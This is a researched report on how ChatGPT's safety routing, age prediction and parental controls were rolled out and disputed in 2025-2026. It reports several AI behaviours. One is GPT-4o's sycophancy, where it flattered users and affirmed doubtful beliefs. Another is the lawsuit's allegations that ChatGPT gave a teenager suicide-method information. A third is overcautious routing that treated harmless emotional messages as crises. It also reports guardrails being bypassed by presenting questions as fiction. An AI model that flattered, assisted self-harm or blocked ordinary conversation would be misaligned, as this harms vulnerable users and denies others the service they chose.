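# Chatbot safety routing, age prediction and parental controls rolled out at scale in 2025

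## What was deployed in 2025, and why

In the autumn of 2025, the companies behind several widely used chatbots began automatically overriding some of their users' choices for safety. OpenAI made the largest changes, in ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users at the time. It started answering emotionally sensitive messages with a different model than the user had picked, gave parents some control over their teenagers' accounts, and from January 2026 estimated from people's behaviour whether they were under 18. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and Meta also placed restrictions on minors.

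A ChatGPT subscriber who has selected GPT-4o, a model many users liked for its warm tone, might write late in a long conversation that she no longer sees the point of getting up. Safety routing could then have another model answer her for a reply or two. Age prediction can affect a user for longer. If the software wrongly guesses that a man of thirty is a teenager, he loses part of the service until he does something about it, even though no single message of his triggered the restrictions.

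Both have experienced an *override*, an automatic action by a chatbot service that sets aside what the user chose or asked for, in order to protect the user or others. ChatGPT also sends hard questions to a slower model, but that is not an override because its purpose is to give a better answer rather than to protect anyone.

Overrides of this sort depend on a *classifier*, a model that sorts messages or accounts into categories such as "signs of acute distress" or "probably under 18". A *false positive* is a case the classifier flags wrongly, like the man of thirty, or a novelist whose sad scene it mistakes for a cry for help. A *false negative* is a case it misses, like a fifteen-year-old who goes on using the adult service. A company can change the *threshold*, the score at which the classifier raises a flag, but with the same classifier, fewer errors of one kind generally mean more of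 the other. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also decides which users are more likely to be affected by errors.

Companies can limit the damage from such mistakes with a *staged rollout*, introducing a change to some users, places or functions first so that faults show before everyone is affected. When OpenAI introduced its always-on agents, called dots, in September 2026, it offered them first to certain paying adults and delayed access for Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

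*Reversibility*, how easily someone can undo an override, has two senses. A user can undo it for themselves, as the man of thirty can by proving his age with a selfie or an identity document to get the adult service back. A company can also undo a change for everyone, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days. A company that can switch a system off overnight may still give misjudged users no way to correct the error until it does, and an appeal that works well doesn't help people who never learn that they need it.

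### The pressures on OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, praise weak ideas and go along with doubtful beliefs, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and afterwards admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, roughly whether people liked an answer when they read it. The episode gave OpenAI a reason to doubt that what users prefer in the moment is good for them. Because the company's own checks had let the update through, users also had a reason to doubt its judgement.

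Problems with GPT-4o remained after OpenAI withdrew one update. In an August 2025 post about its aims for ChatGPT, the company acknowledged that the model had failed, in what it called rare instances, to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was developing tools to detect distress. Users who saw a reminder could still carry on with the same model, so the reminders did not override their choice.

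On 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Users complained immediately. Some had lost a working routine, as Platformer reported in *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, while others felt they had lost a companion; one wrote, in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within three days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back, and paying users had it again on 12 August. Altman conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake, and promised that ChatGPT would show which model was answering.

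OpenAI switched users to GPT-5 to replace old products, not to protect anyone, so the switch does not count as an override. It matters because of what everyone involved learned from it just before the overrides began. Platformer concluded that AI companies should give several months' notice before shutting off a model, and should offer users control or, failing that, transparency. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, so anyone who selected it that September was paying for a choice that safety routing would soon override.

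On 26 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI restored GPT-4o because users were attached to it, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and Altman in San Francisco over the suicide of their son Adam. He had died in April at the age of 16. He had started using ChatGPT for homework questions in September 2024 and was a paying subscriber. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a suicide note. They argue that GPT-4o's design was defective because it fostered attachment through its lasting memory of intimate details, its human-like manner and its habit of affirming whatever the user felt.

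The complaint sets out seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The Raines want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. In an allegation that bears directly on overrides, the parents contend that OpenAI's own systems had tracked their son's decline but never stopped it. If that is true, the failure was more one of action than of detection.

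OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It argued that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had bypassed its warnings by presenting his questions as work on a fictional character, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. If that figure is right, the system detected possible risk many times, and the question is whether it was enough to refer a 16-year-old to a helpline and continue the conversation. Switching to a different model or notifying a parent goes further than giving a helpline number.

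The legal threat was serious by then. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida had allowed most of the claims to proceed in Megan Garcia's earlier lawsuit against Character.AI's maker and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge also rejected the idea that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output, as Law Street Media recounts in *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle and committed to new safety features for users under 18.

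The Raine suit has not produced a comparable ruling on its merits. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined it with 11 other ChatGPT cases in a single proceeding, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also stayed all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned. In August 2026 the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, was still settling which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The proceeding is likely to grow, because lawyers filed four more private suits in October and expected them to join it.

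Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge in the October suits is that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. The states also complain that some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to bypass. A company that announces a protection therefore takes on a new legal risk, because the announcement can support a claim of deception if the protection fails.

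On 11 September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots and minors. It demanded information from Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how chatbots affect children and what the companies were doing to reduce harm, restrict use by children and teenagers, and comply with the federal rule on children's online privacy. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any firm of breaking the law.

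No findings from that inquiry appear to have come out by late 2026. The FTC's October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic belong to a different investigation, begun that summer, into possible breaches of consumer-protection law. The subpoenas seek documents on subjects including safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus* connects the investigation chiefly with a run of cybersecurity incidents involving AI agents.

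### The 120-day plan

OpenAI published its plan on 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued and nine days before the FTC opened its inquiry. The inquiry may have hastened what came later, but its public announcement cannot explain a plan that preceded it. The deaths and the lawsuits are a better explanation. On the day of the Raine filing, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had planned to wait until its next major update to say more about users in distress, but that recent "heartbreaking cases" had changed its mind. This is good evidence that the cases brought the announcement forward. It is less clear whether they prompted the work itself, since OpenAI said that the work was already under way and that it had begun building features for families earlier in the year.

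OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan for the next 120 days, through the end of December. It named four areas of work: reaching more people in crisis, making emergency services and expert help easier to get to, connecting users with trusted contacts, and protecting teenagers. OpenAI presented the post as a preview of where the product was going before each launch.

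OpenAI made two concrete commitments. It would "soon" send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, regardless of which model the user had selected. Within a month, it would also let parents link their account to that of a teenager aged 13 or over, manage some settings, and receive a notification if the system detected acute distress. Rules for age-appropriate answers would be on by default.

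In its post, OpenAI gave acute distress as an example of a sensitive conversation but did not define the category's limits. The post included no launch date for routing, no error rate, no measure of success, and no way for adults to opt out. People who read it in September knew that some chats would be switched to a different model, but subscribers who do not follow company blogs would have had to find out by using the product.

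OpenAI justified the change by citing tests in which its reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. That evidence is relevant but indirect, because a model can follow its guidelines and still not help a frightened person. The Decoder wrote in *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* that it was not yet clear whether the switch would make a difference, but it pointed to Spiral-Bench, a test on which reasoning models were far less likely to reinforce dangerous beliefs.

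OpenAI had also convened a council of outside specialists in youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction to advise it on well-being, and it drew on a network of more than 250 physicians. Over 90 of these physicians had contributed to research on how its models should behave in mental-health contexts. OpenAI remained accountable for the decisions, and nobody outside the company could hold back a launch.

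Some of the work took longer than the 120 days. In a 2026 update, OpenAI still described notifications to a trusted contact as a future feature. Age prediction, which the 2 September plan had not mentioned, reached ordinary accounts in early 2026.

### The deployments in order

- **2 September 2025.** OpenAI publishes the 120-day plan.
- **16 September 2025.** OpenAI announces that it is building age prediction for ChatGPT.
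- **Late September 2025.** OpenAI begins to route sensitive messages away from the model the user selected.
- **29 September 2025.** OpenAI launches parental controls.
- **3 October 2025.** OpenAI launches an updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model, which becomes the destination for sensitive messages that month.
- **November 2025.** Character.AI closes open-ended chat to users under 18.
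- **January 2026.** OpenAI starts to apply age prediction to ChatGPT accounts. Meta announces that it will suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.
- **February 2026.** OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT.
- **14 May 2026.** OpenAI describes updates meant to catch risk that emerges over time, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).
- **August 2026.** OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18.

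Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI for at least $2 billion in November 2026. He regards ChatGPT for Teens as a further push into the youth market, not a protection, and says OpenAI already knew its product was unsafe for children. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), he also alleges that until August 2026 any child over 13 could sign up with a phone number or an email address without confirming that a parent had agreed. If so, for almost a year the parental controls of September 2025 reached only families who chose to set them up.

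## How ChatGPT's safety routing worked and how it was changed

Unlike the parental controls, safety routing worked without anyone setting it up. OpenAI built it on the *router* that came with GPT-5 in August 2025. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models, and the router decided when a question needed deeper reasoning (Fortune, 2025). According to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router took account of the type of question, its complexity, the tools an answer would need and any explicit request to "think hard". It also learned from users' behaviour, and when people reached their usage limits, it sent their questions to smaller versions of the models.

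Sending hard questions to a reasoning model is called *capability routing*. Safety routing used the same router, so a user who noticed an unfamiliar tone could not easily tell whether capability routing, safety routing or a usage limit had caused it.

### One message, step by step

ChatGPT's safety system checked each message before any model replied. For example, a subscriber using GPT-4o for help with a job application might write that employers keep turning her down and that she can't see the point of going on. A classifier would check that message for signs of distress, taking the earlier conversation into account because "I can't go on" means something different in a chat about marathon training. If the classifier flagged the message, the router would pass it to another model, which would write the reply. Her next message would go through the same check, so GPT-4o could answer again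 if she returned to her covering letter.

A second model can take over partway through a chat because a language model generates each reply from the transcript, which the service supplies every time. The second model receives GPT-4o's earlier replies, and when GPT-4o resumes, the transcript includes the second model's reply.

In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly confirmed that routing worked message by message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on his blog. Temporary switches could still be frequent. Someone who used ChatGPT mainly to talk about a bereavement could trigger the classifier with most of her messages and seldom get a reply from the model she had selected.

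OpenAI does not appear to have published how the classifier scores a message, what threshold it uses, how much of the earlier conversation counts, or what share of messages the router redirects. The name "gpt-5-chat-safety", which many accounts give for the substitute model, comes from users who examined ChatGPT's technical data, including Lex in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Turley spoke only of "a reasoning model or GPT-5 designed to handle these contexts with extra care", which could mean a special version of GPT-5, as users concluded, or GPT-5 itself.

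Outsiders have few ways to settle such questions. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune in August that OpenAI's models were a black box, so nobody outside the company could rule out that GPT-4 had used routing. Users could find evidence that a different model had answered, but had to infer what in their message had caused the switch.

### Why OpenAI expected another model to be safer

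OpenAI first chose reasoning models partly because of how it trains them. In *deliberative alignment*, OpenAI teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about which ones apply before answering. A fast chat model answers without this step. With the job applicant's message, the step gives the model a chance to connect the practical question with the despair that came before it.

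OpenAI describes another method, *safe completion*, in which the model refuses the unsafe parts of a request and responds cautiously to whatever it can safely address, rather than complying with or refusing the whole request. If the job applicant asked for information she could use to hurt herself, the model would withhold it but could still respond to her distress and direct her to help. OpenAI used this method in fine-tuning GPT-5, so it applied to both the fast and reasoning versions.

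These methods give reason to expect better replies, but they do not show that switching models mid-conversation helps. Switching also has a drawback, because the chatbot's tone changes just after a person has confided something painful. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which supports the choice of substitute model. But they rated each model's responses, so the comparison does not measure how people react to the switch.

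### How the trigger widened

On 27 or 28 September, Turley said that the system might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". This was broader than the emergencies readers could reasonably have pictured from OpenAI's plan of 2 September, which gave acute distress as an example. A person can write emotionally about a divorce, a dead pet or a novel's ending without being in any danger.

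Turley introduced the wider description with the words "as we previously mentioned". This was only partly right, because the early September post had covered sensitive conversations in general terms but had not mentioned emotional topics. The Decoder concluded that Turley had extended the switch to any conversation that touched on emotional topics, though he said only that the system "may" switch. The same article cited a user's tests in which harmless personal prompts often triggered the router, which suggests that the system in use was closer to Turley's description than to the one in the September post.

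In its release notes for 3 October, OpenAI narrowed its description again, saying the router handled sensitive parts of conversations, "such as those showing signs of acute distress". By late 2026 its notes referred only to switching "for safety purposes", which could include matters unrelated to a user's state of mind. It is therefore hard to tell how much the trigger changed and how much OpenAI was describing the same trigger differently. OpenAI has not defined the trigger precisely enough for users to predict whether a given message would cause a switch.

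In a footnote to its October figures, OpenAI wrote that dangerous conversations are so rare that it had to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of them. The footnote is about measuring these conversations and does not give the router's threshold, but a router meant to detect the same rare cases faces the same trade-off. A broad category such as "emotional topics" also brings in many more harmless messages than one limited to acute distress.

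### The revision of 3 October

Within a week of Turley's statement, OpenAI changed the model that received sensitive messages. On 3 October it began to release an updated GPT-5 Instant, which it had trained to recognise distress more accurately, calm a conversation down and point people to crisis services. OpenAI said that this fast model now performed as well as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions. GPT-5 Instant would now receive sensitive messages from users who had selected GPT-5 Auto (the setting that let the router choose the model) or any non-reasoning model. OpenAI said the change would give people a helpful reply sooner.

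Some press reports did not reflect this change and still described reasoning models as the destination. The account of distress routing in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, published that December, is hard to reconcile with the release notes. The notes are the better source because OpenAI wrote them about its own product when it made the change, and a safety overview that OpenAI issued the same month repeats them almost word for word.

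The revision covered only those two groups of users. OpenAI did not say it would move people who had selected a reasoning model, such as GPT-5 Thinking, to the faster model, so they presumably kept their chosen model.

OpenAI's September argument for routing relied on a model thinking before it answers, so it could not justify sending conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which does not work that way. In October, OpenAI instead cited the model's specific training for conversations about distress and its own finding that the fast model had caught up. The word "now" in that finding implies that GPT-5 Instant had been worse at these conversations until the update. If so, choosing a reasoning model made sense in September, and replacing it in October did too if the finding was sound.

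The revision made the override a smaller change for people on GPT-5 Auto, who had already left the choice of model to ChatGPT and many of whose ordinary messages would have gone to the fast model anyway. Subscribers who had deliberately chosen an older model, such as GPT-4o, still lost it when their messages were rerouted, so safety routing after 3 October affected them most. Free users were less affected because they could not select GPT-4o, and from 22 October GPT-5 Instant was the default even for people who used ChatGPT without signing in.

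Faster replies may also have made a switch harder to notice, because GPT-5 Instant answers about as quickly as GPT-4o, while a reasoning model pauses first. In the same release note, OpenAI only repeated Turley's promise that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

### The switching that users could avoid

Turley compared safety routing to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to reasoning models. The mechanisms were alike, but users had more control over this earlier capability routing. Within days of GPT-5's launch in August 2025, OpenAI had added "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Users could avoid capability routing by choosing a mode. They could not avoid safety routing by choosing a model, because it was designed to work regardless of the selection.

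Over the following year OpenAI gave users more control over capability routing, then removed that routing from most personal accounts. When it released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, it stopped automatically switching users of the free service and Go, its cheapest subscription, to a reasoning model. They got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could select Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said this was "to maximize choice". Cost may have mattered too, since The Decoder pointed out that the new default was the fastest and cheapest model in its series. The Decoder argued that OpenAI should have taught people when a slower answer is worth the wait, because users tend to assume that faster is better.

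Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept automatic switching for longer. In March 2026 OpenAI gave them a control to turn it on or off. In the spring and summer, when GPT-5.5 was the default, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might not show any reasoning when Instant passed a request to Thinking and the reasoning was brief, so subscribers who left switching on could not always see it working. On 14 September 2026 OpenAI retired this switching for Plus and Pro subscribers worldwide, who then had to select more reasoning themselves if they wanted it. OpenAI added in the same notice that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

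OpenAI first gave users ways to avoid the switching meant to improve their answers, then removed that switching for most of them. It kept the switching that overrode their choice of model and gave them no comparable control over it. This position is coherent, because a person in crisis may not be able to judge which model would serve them best. Someone who declines a reasoning model for a maths problem risks a worse answer, but they can see the problem and correct it by asking again. A general off switch would also be available to the people OpenAI most wanted to protect.

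OpenAI changed automatic switching separately for different plans, gave some subscribers a control for it and later withdrew it worldwide. It could therefore also have built a control for safety routing, so it can't claim that it was unable to. OpenAI decided not to give users that choice, and it has to justify the decision.

### What kind of test it was

Turley called the system a test. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* reports that he also said OpenAI wanted to learn from real-world use before a wider rollout. Within days, OpenAI replaced the model the system routed to.

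The test may not have produced the improvement. OpenAI attributed the change to progress on GPT-5 Instant. Training and checking an update normally takes longer than the few days between Turley's statement and the release, so the update was probably under way before users complained. OpenAI has not published any results from the test, so nobody outside the company can tell what it learned from routing real conversations.

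OpenAI also does not appear to have disclosed how many people were in the test, how it selected them, or which countries and plans it included. It gave more detail when it began testing advertisements in February 2026. It said that test would cover a subset of logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans, so people could tell whether they might be included, and it listed sensitive subjects beside which no advertisement would appear. Turley's statement gave no such description, so "test" might have meant a small sample or a large share of GPT-4o users.

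OpenAI also handled the timing poorly. After the preview of 2 September, it began routing live conversations without telling the people involved. According to Lex, users made the switches public on 27 September, a day before Turley explained them. He opened by acknowledging the strong reactions to GPT-4o's responses, so his explanation was a reply to complaints. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that subscribers could not turn the routing off and had little indication of when it was happening.

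As Altman had promised in August, users could see which model had answered by moving the cursor over the regenerate button, but they could not tell from its name why it had been used. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user described replies labelled "GPT-5 used" in emotional and creative chats, and could not tell whether OpenAI had substituted the model or the label was wrong. A short note beside the reply, saying that ChatGPT had changed models because of the subject, would have answered the question.

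That confusion also makes the test less informative. Users who think the software is faulty may abandon the chat, start another or rephrase a harmless message, and OpenAI can't learn from these reactions whether the substitute model gave a better answer. Users can ask ChatGPT which model is active, but this helps only those who already suspect a switch.

OpenAI previewed its safety routing, tested it and revised it quickly, which are all reasonable steps in a careful launch. But it ran the test in a way that left participants unable to recognise it and outsiders unable to assess it. OpenAI could have notified participants without letting them opt out.

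### Routing and its disclosure in late 2026

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT. GPT-4o was the model subscribers had most wanted to keep, and GPT-5 Instant had been answering their sensitive messages. In the retirement notice, OpenAI did not say which model would receive those messages next. It has since replaced its default models several times, so a user in late 2026 cannot assume that the October 2025 arrangement still applies in detail.

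OpenAI also now relies on methods that keep the same model but change the information it considers. In May 2026 it described *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier conversations that may be relevant in serious situations. If someone hints at self-harm in one chat and asks a seemingly innocent question in another the next day, a summary can help the model connect the two. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI said it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. At the time, they covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

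OpenAI presented the summaries as context for the model that answers, and did not say that they also influence the router. They could reduce the need for switching by helping the default model recognise danger. Users may also find them harder to notice than a switch, because the model stays the same.

Safety switching still existed in the autumn. An October version of OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said that Instant would not move to a higher level of thinking even if Plus and Pro subscribers asked it to think harder, but that ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety. OpenAI had removed that passage by the time it updated the page to include GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October, and had not restored it in a later version that covers GPT-6.2.

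OpenAI probably still switches models for safety reasons, although its main help page on choosing a model no longer mentions it. OpenAI deleted the page's whole paragraph on automatic changes, including the part on capability routing, which suggests that someone was tidying the page. The release note of 14 September was still in place at the end of October, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced an end to safety switching. Subscribers who check the help page to learn why an answer sounds different will not find the explanation there.

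Routing works somewhat differently for organisations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, from autumn 2026, tells large employers and universities that older models may still route requests automatically for safety or for personal finance features. OpenAI may have specified older models because it trusts its current ones to handle sensitive messages without help, although it has not said so. Smaller companies still have capability routing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* explains that ChatGPT can add reasoning while Instant is selected, and that users can manage this in their settings.

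OpenAI can disclose just as little when it limits access to models for other reasons. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a 2026 thread on its forum, subscribers complained that they were getting a lesser model than the one they had paid for. The company replied that it might temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, and that it could not give further details about its checks. Such limits are separate from safety routing for distress, but they are another possible reason a subscriber might receive an unexpected model in 2026, and OpenAI may decline to tell her whether they apply.

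Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives users more control over a similar mechanism. When its safeguards flag a message to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, the service switches to a less capable model by default. If users turn the switching off, Anthropic instead pauses the conversation so that they can edit the message or send it to the other model themselves. The safeguard stays in force, but users know about it. OpenAI could not copy this design unchanged for users in distress, because Anthropic built it for other risks, such as misuse in cybersecurity. A pause that a programmer can tolerate could leave someone in crisis without a reply.

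## User objections to unannounced model switching

ChatGPT users discovered safety routing through technical details that OpenAI's servers sent with each reply. The chat page did not display these details, but anyone could view them with a browser's developer tools. In late September 2025, some users noticed that the details named a model they had not selected, and one of them posted the finding on X on 27 September.

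Lex reproduces three of the entries. One shows that an "auto-switcher" was active, another shows that it had chosen the model for that message, and the third names the model that answered, gpt-5-chat-safety. A wrong label on the screen would not leave such a record, so the entries are good evidence that OpenAI's servers were switching models deliberately, though they don't include the reason.

The Decoder reported that other users got similar results. Some also found a different substitute, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which seemed to handle possible requests for something illegal. A user who saw an unfamiliar model name that month might therefore have triggered a filter unrelated to distress.

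Customer support confirmed the switching to some users who asked. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber wrote that support had described a "safety routing" test, but still suspected a bug. The petition *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* reported that support had called the rerouting expected behaviour.

### Lex's 48 exchanges

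On 28 September, Lex analysed 48 exchanges in which the user addressed ChatGPT as a character called Nexus. Lex picked out the messages that gpt-5-chat-safety had answered and sorted them by what the user seemed to be doing. They included two with no sign of distress: a pleased remark to Nexus that something was "a welcome one", and a question about how Nexus's opinion differed from that of the underlying language model.

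The most informative evidence is a pair of requests for a summary. GPT-5 answered "Distil that last reply for me", but ChatGPT passed "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" to gpt-5-chat-safety. The task was the same, so it can't explain the difference. Lex concluded that the classifier was reacting to signs of a personal relationship with the model.

The two messages can't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. The rerouted message contained both praise and a name, so either could have triggered the switch. The messages also came at different points in a conversation, and the classifier may have taken earlier messages into account. Lex could have separated these causes by sending two versions several times each in new chats, one with only the praise and one with only the name.

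The data also come from one user and one persona. Lex inferred the triggers from messages that ChatGPT had already rerouted, which provides little evidence of how many similar messages it did not reroute. A DeepSeek language model, run locally, helped to analyse the data, and a chatbot can give a convincing reason for a switch even when it is not the real one. Lex published the raw data, so others can check the interpretation.

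Lex calls the evidence irrefutable, which is too strong for a theory about what the classifier detects. But Lex did find several cheerful messages that the router sent to the safety model, and even one is enough to show that the router did not act only on acute distress.

Lex's exchanges took place on GPT-5 Auto, where ChatGPT chose the model anyway, so they do not cover the most disputed cases, in which subscribers had selected GPT-4o. The evidence for those cases comes mainly from the subscribers' complaints and from the labels ChatGPT attached to its replies.

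### The objections and OpenAI's replies

OpenAI gave its fullest public response on 28 October 2025, a month after the discovery, when Altman took viewers' questions in a livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). So many questions concerned GPT-4o that he skipped some.

Many subscribers objected that ChatGPT offered them a choice of models and then ignored it. One user Nield quotes called the model menu "basically UI theater". Altman replied that OpenAI did not want people to feel it was "routing them around models", and that adults should make their own choices within limits. Asked whether users could opt out by signing a waiver, he said OpenAI would not do the equivalent of selling heroin, even to someone who had signed one. He added that adults who verified their age would get "quite a lot of flexibility", but did not say whether that would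 include turning off the routing.

Altman's answer to one viewer's question caused a lasting dispute. According to the published transcript, the viewer asked whether adults would get older models back without "rewriting", and Altman answered yes. The #keep4o movement, a campaign by users who want OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, quotes the word as "rerouting", which makes more sense in context, and treats his answer as a promise. A one-word answer in a quick question session is weak evidence of a plan, but subscribers who heard it could reasonably have expected the routing to end for adults.

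In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a forum user objected to the lack of notice, writing that they could accept GPT-5 but had "the right to know who I'm talking to". They said the interface still displayed GPT-4o. Another subscriber, in *There’s been no official announcement, no consent, and OpenAI is now pushing*, said that GPT-5 was clearly visible under the replies. Both could be right, because the menu could show GPT-4o while the label on a reply named GPT-5.

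When a viewer asked why safety required "lying to users" about the model, Altman said, "I think we mis-rolled this one out". He explained that OpenAI had wanted to let people keep GPT-4o while moving them to another model when GPT-4o's behaviour could be harmful, but he gave no reason for switching them without a notice in the chat. He admitted that OpenAI had communicated the change badly.

Other objections concerned what subscribers had paid for. *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* states that many people bought the Plus plan specifically for GPT-4o. Lex argues that silently substituting another model gives customers a different product from the one they selected and could be a deceptive practice under Australian consumer law.

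The strength of that argument depends on what OpenAI had promised. According to the petition's organisers, a help page stated that GPT-4o "remains under Legacy models in the model picker" for paid users. Read literally, this promises only that the model will be listed in a menu, though few customers would expect to select one model and get answers from another. OpenAI does not appear to have offered refunds or explained why none were due, and no court seems to have ruled on the complaint about payment.

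Other users felt that OpenAI was treating them as children or patients. Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked when no children are around. Lex objected that OpenAI was in effect labelling everyone it rerouted as a possible crisis case, often for simply expressing a feeling.

Altman had partly conceded this point on 14 October, two weeks before the livestream. In a post reproduced in TechRadar's *Sam Altman promises 'new version of ChatGPT' that behaves more like GPT‑4o*, he acknowledged that OpenAI's restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems, but defended them because the issue was serious. In the livestream he said that OpenAI also had a duty to adults who were not in a state of mind to choose what they really wanted. He promised more freedom once the company could verify ages and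 recognise a true mental health crisis.

Age verification would help only the adults whom ChatGPT treats as minors, because proof of age doesn't show whether someone is in distress. To stop treating healthy adults as if they were in distress, OpenAI would need a classifier that detects distress more accurately or a setting that lets users opt out of model switching.

The objection with the most serious practical consequences came from people who relied on GPT-4o to respond consistently. Some neurodivergent users, and others under stress, had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and manage their days. In November they told OpenAI that it now reacted overcautiously to neutral statements and lost track of conversations more often, according to The Decoder. For someone who depends on a steady tone, a sudden change can be upsetting even if a clinician would rate the new reply as better.

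The #keep4o movement has tried to measure this harm in a survey of 604 people. According to its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), 79 per cent of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said routing had made it harder or impossible to use. But the respondents chose to take part in a survey run by a campaign to save the model, so the figure isn't a reliable measure of how common the problem was among disabled users in general. The movement also compares the improvement people reported in their lives to the effect of antidepressants, a claim that needs far better evidence than a self-selected survey.

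The movement reports that disabled users often avoided ChatGPT during a crisis because they did not want the router to intervene. This finding still deserves a proper study, because if many people did so, safety routing was driving away some of those it was meant to help.

In the livestream, Altman said that most adults could use GPT-4o without trouble, but that it could make things worse for people in a fragile psychiatric state. He did not address people for whom the switching itself was the problem, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply about accessibility.

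### How many people protested

On 27 September, the day the discovery became public, a user started the petition *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT*. It called for an opt-out or an "Adult Mode", and for ChatGPT to notify users whenever it rerouted them. By May 2026 it had 3,850 signatures, or between five and six per million weekly ChatGPT users when routing began. Another petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, had 513 signatures by June.

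Those totals are a poor measure of how widespread the dissatisfaction was, because most ChatGPT users will never have seen either petition. It would be fairer to compare them with the number of subscribers who chose an older model and talked to it about personal matters, but OpenAI has not published that number.

The largest recorded protest took place on Reddit. After releasing GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, OpenAI invited questions about it in the r/OpenAI forum. The Decoder reported that the post had over 1,200 comments and more than 1,300 downvotes within hours. Safety routing was the biggest grievance. People said ChatGPT had switched models after they complained about work, wrote romantic dialogue or described a fight in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Some asked why ChatGPT had a model menu if it could override their selection, and wanted paying customers to be able to turn the router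 off.

By then some of the replies carried the label "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". This made it clearer than a bare model name did that ChatGPT had switched models, but the label didn't include a reason. The replacement was a reasoning model, although the 3 October revision was supposed to send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI may have changed the destination again, or the label may have come from a separate filter, such as the one for possibly illegal requests.

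In *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, the blogger Zvi reports that OpenAI's staff posted 59 replies to about 1,100 Reddit comments and skipped most of the popular questions. The replies were hard to find because Reddit's software hid them as suspicious until someone approved them, and users then downvoted many of them. Zvi pieced together the main points from what remained.

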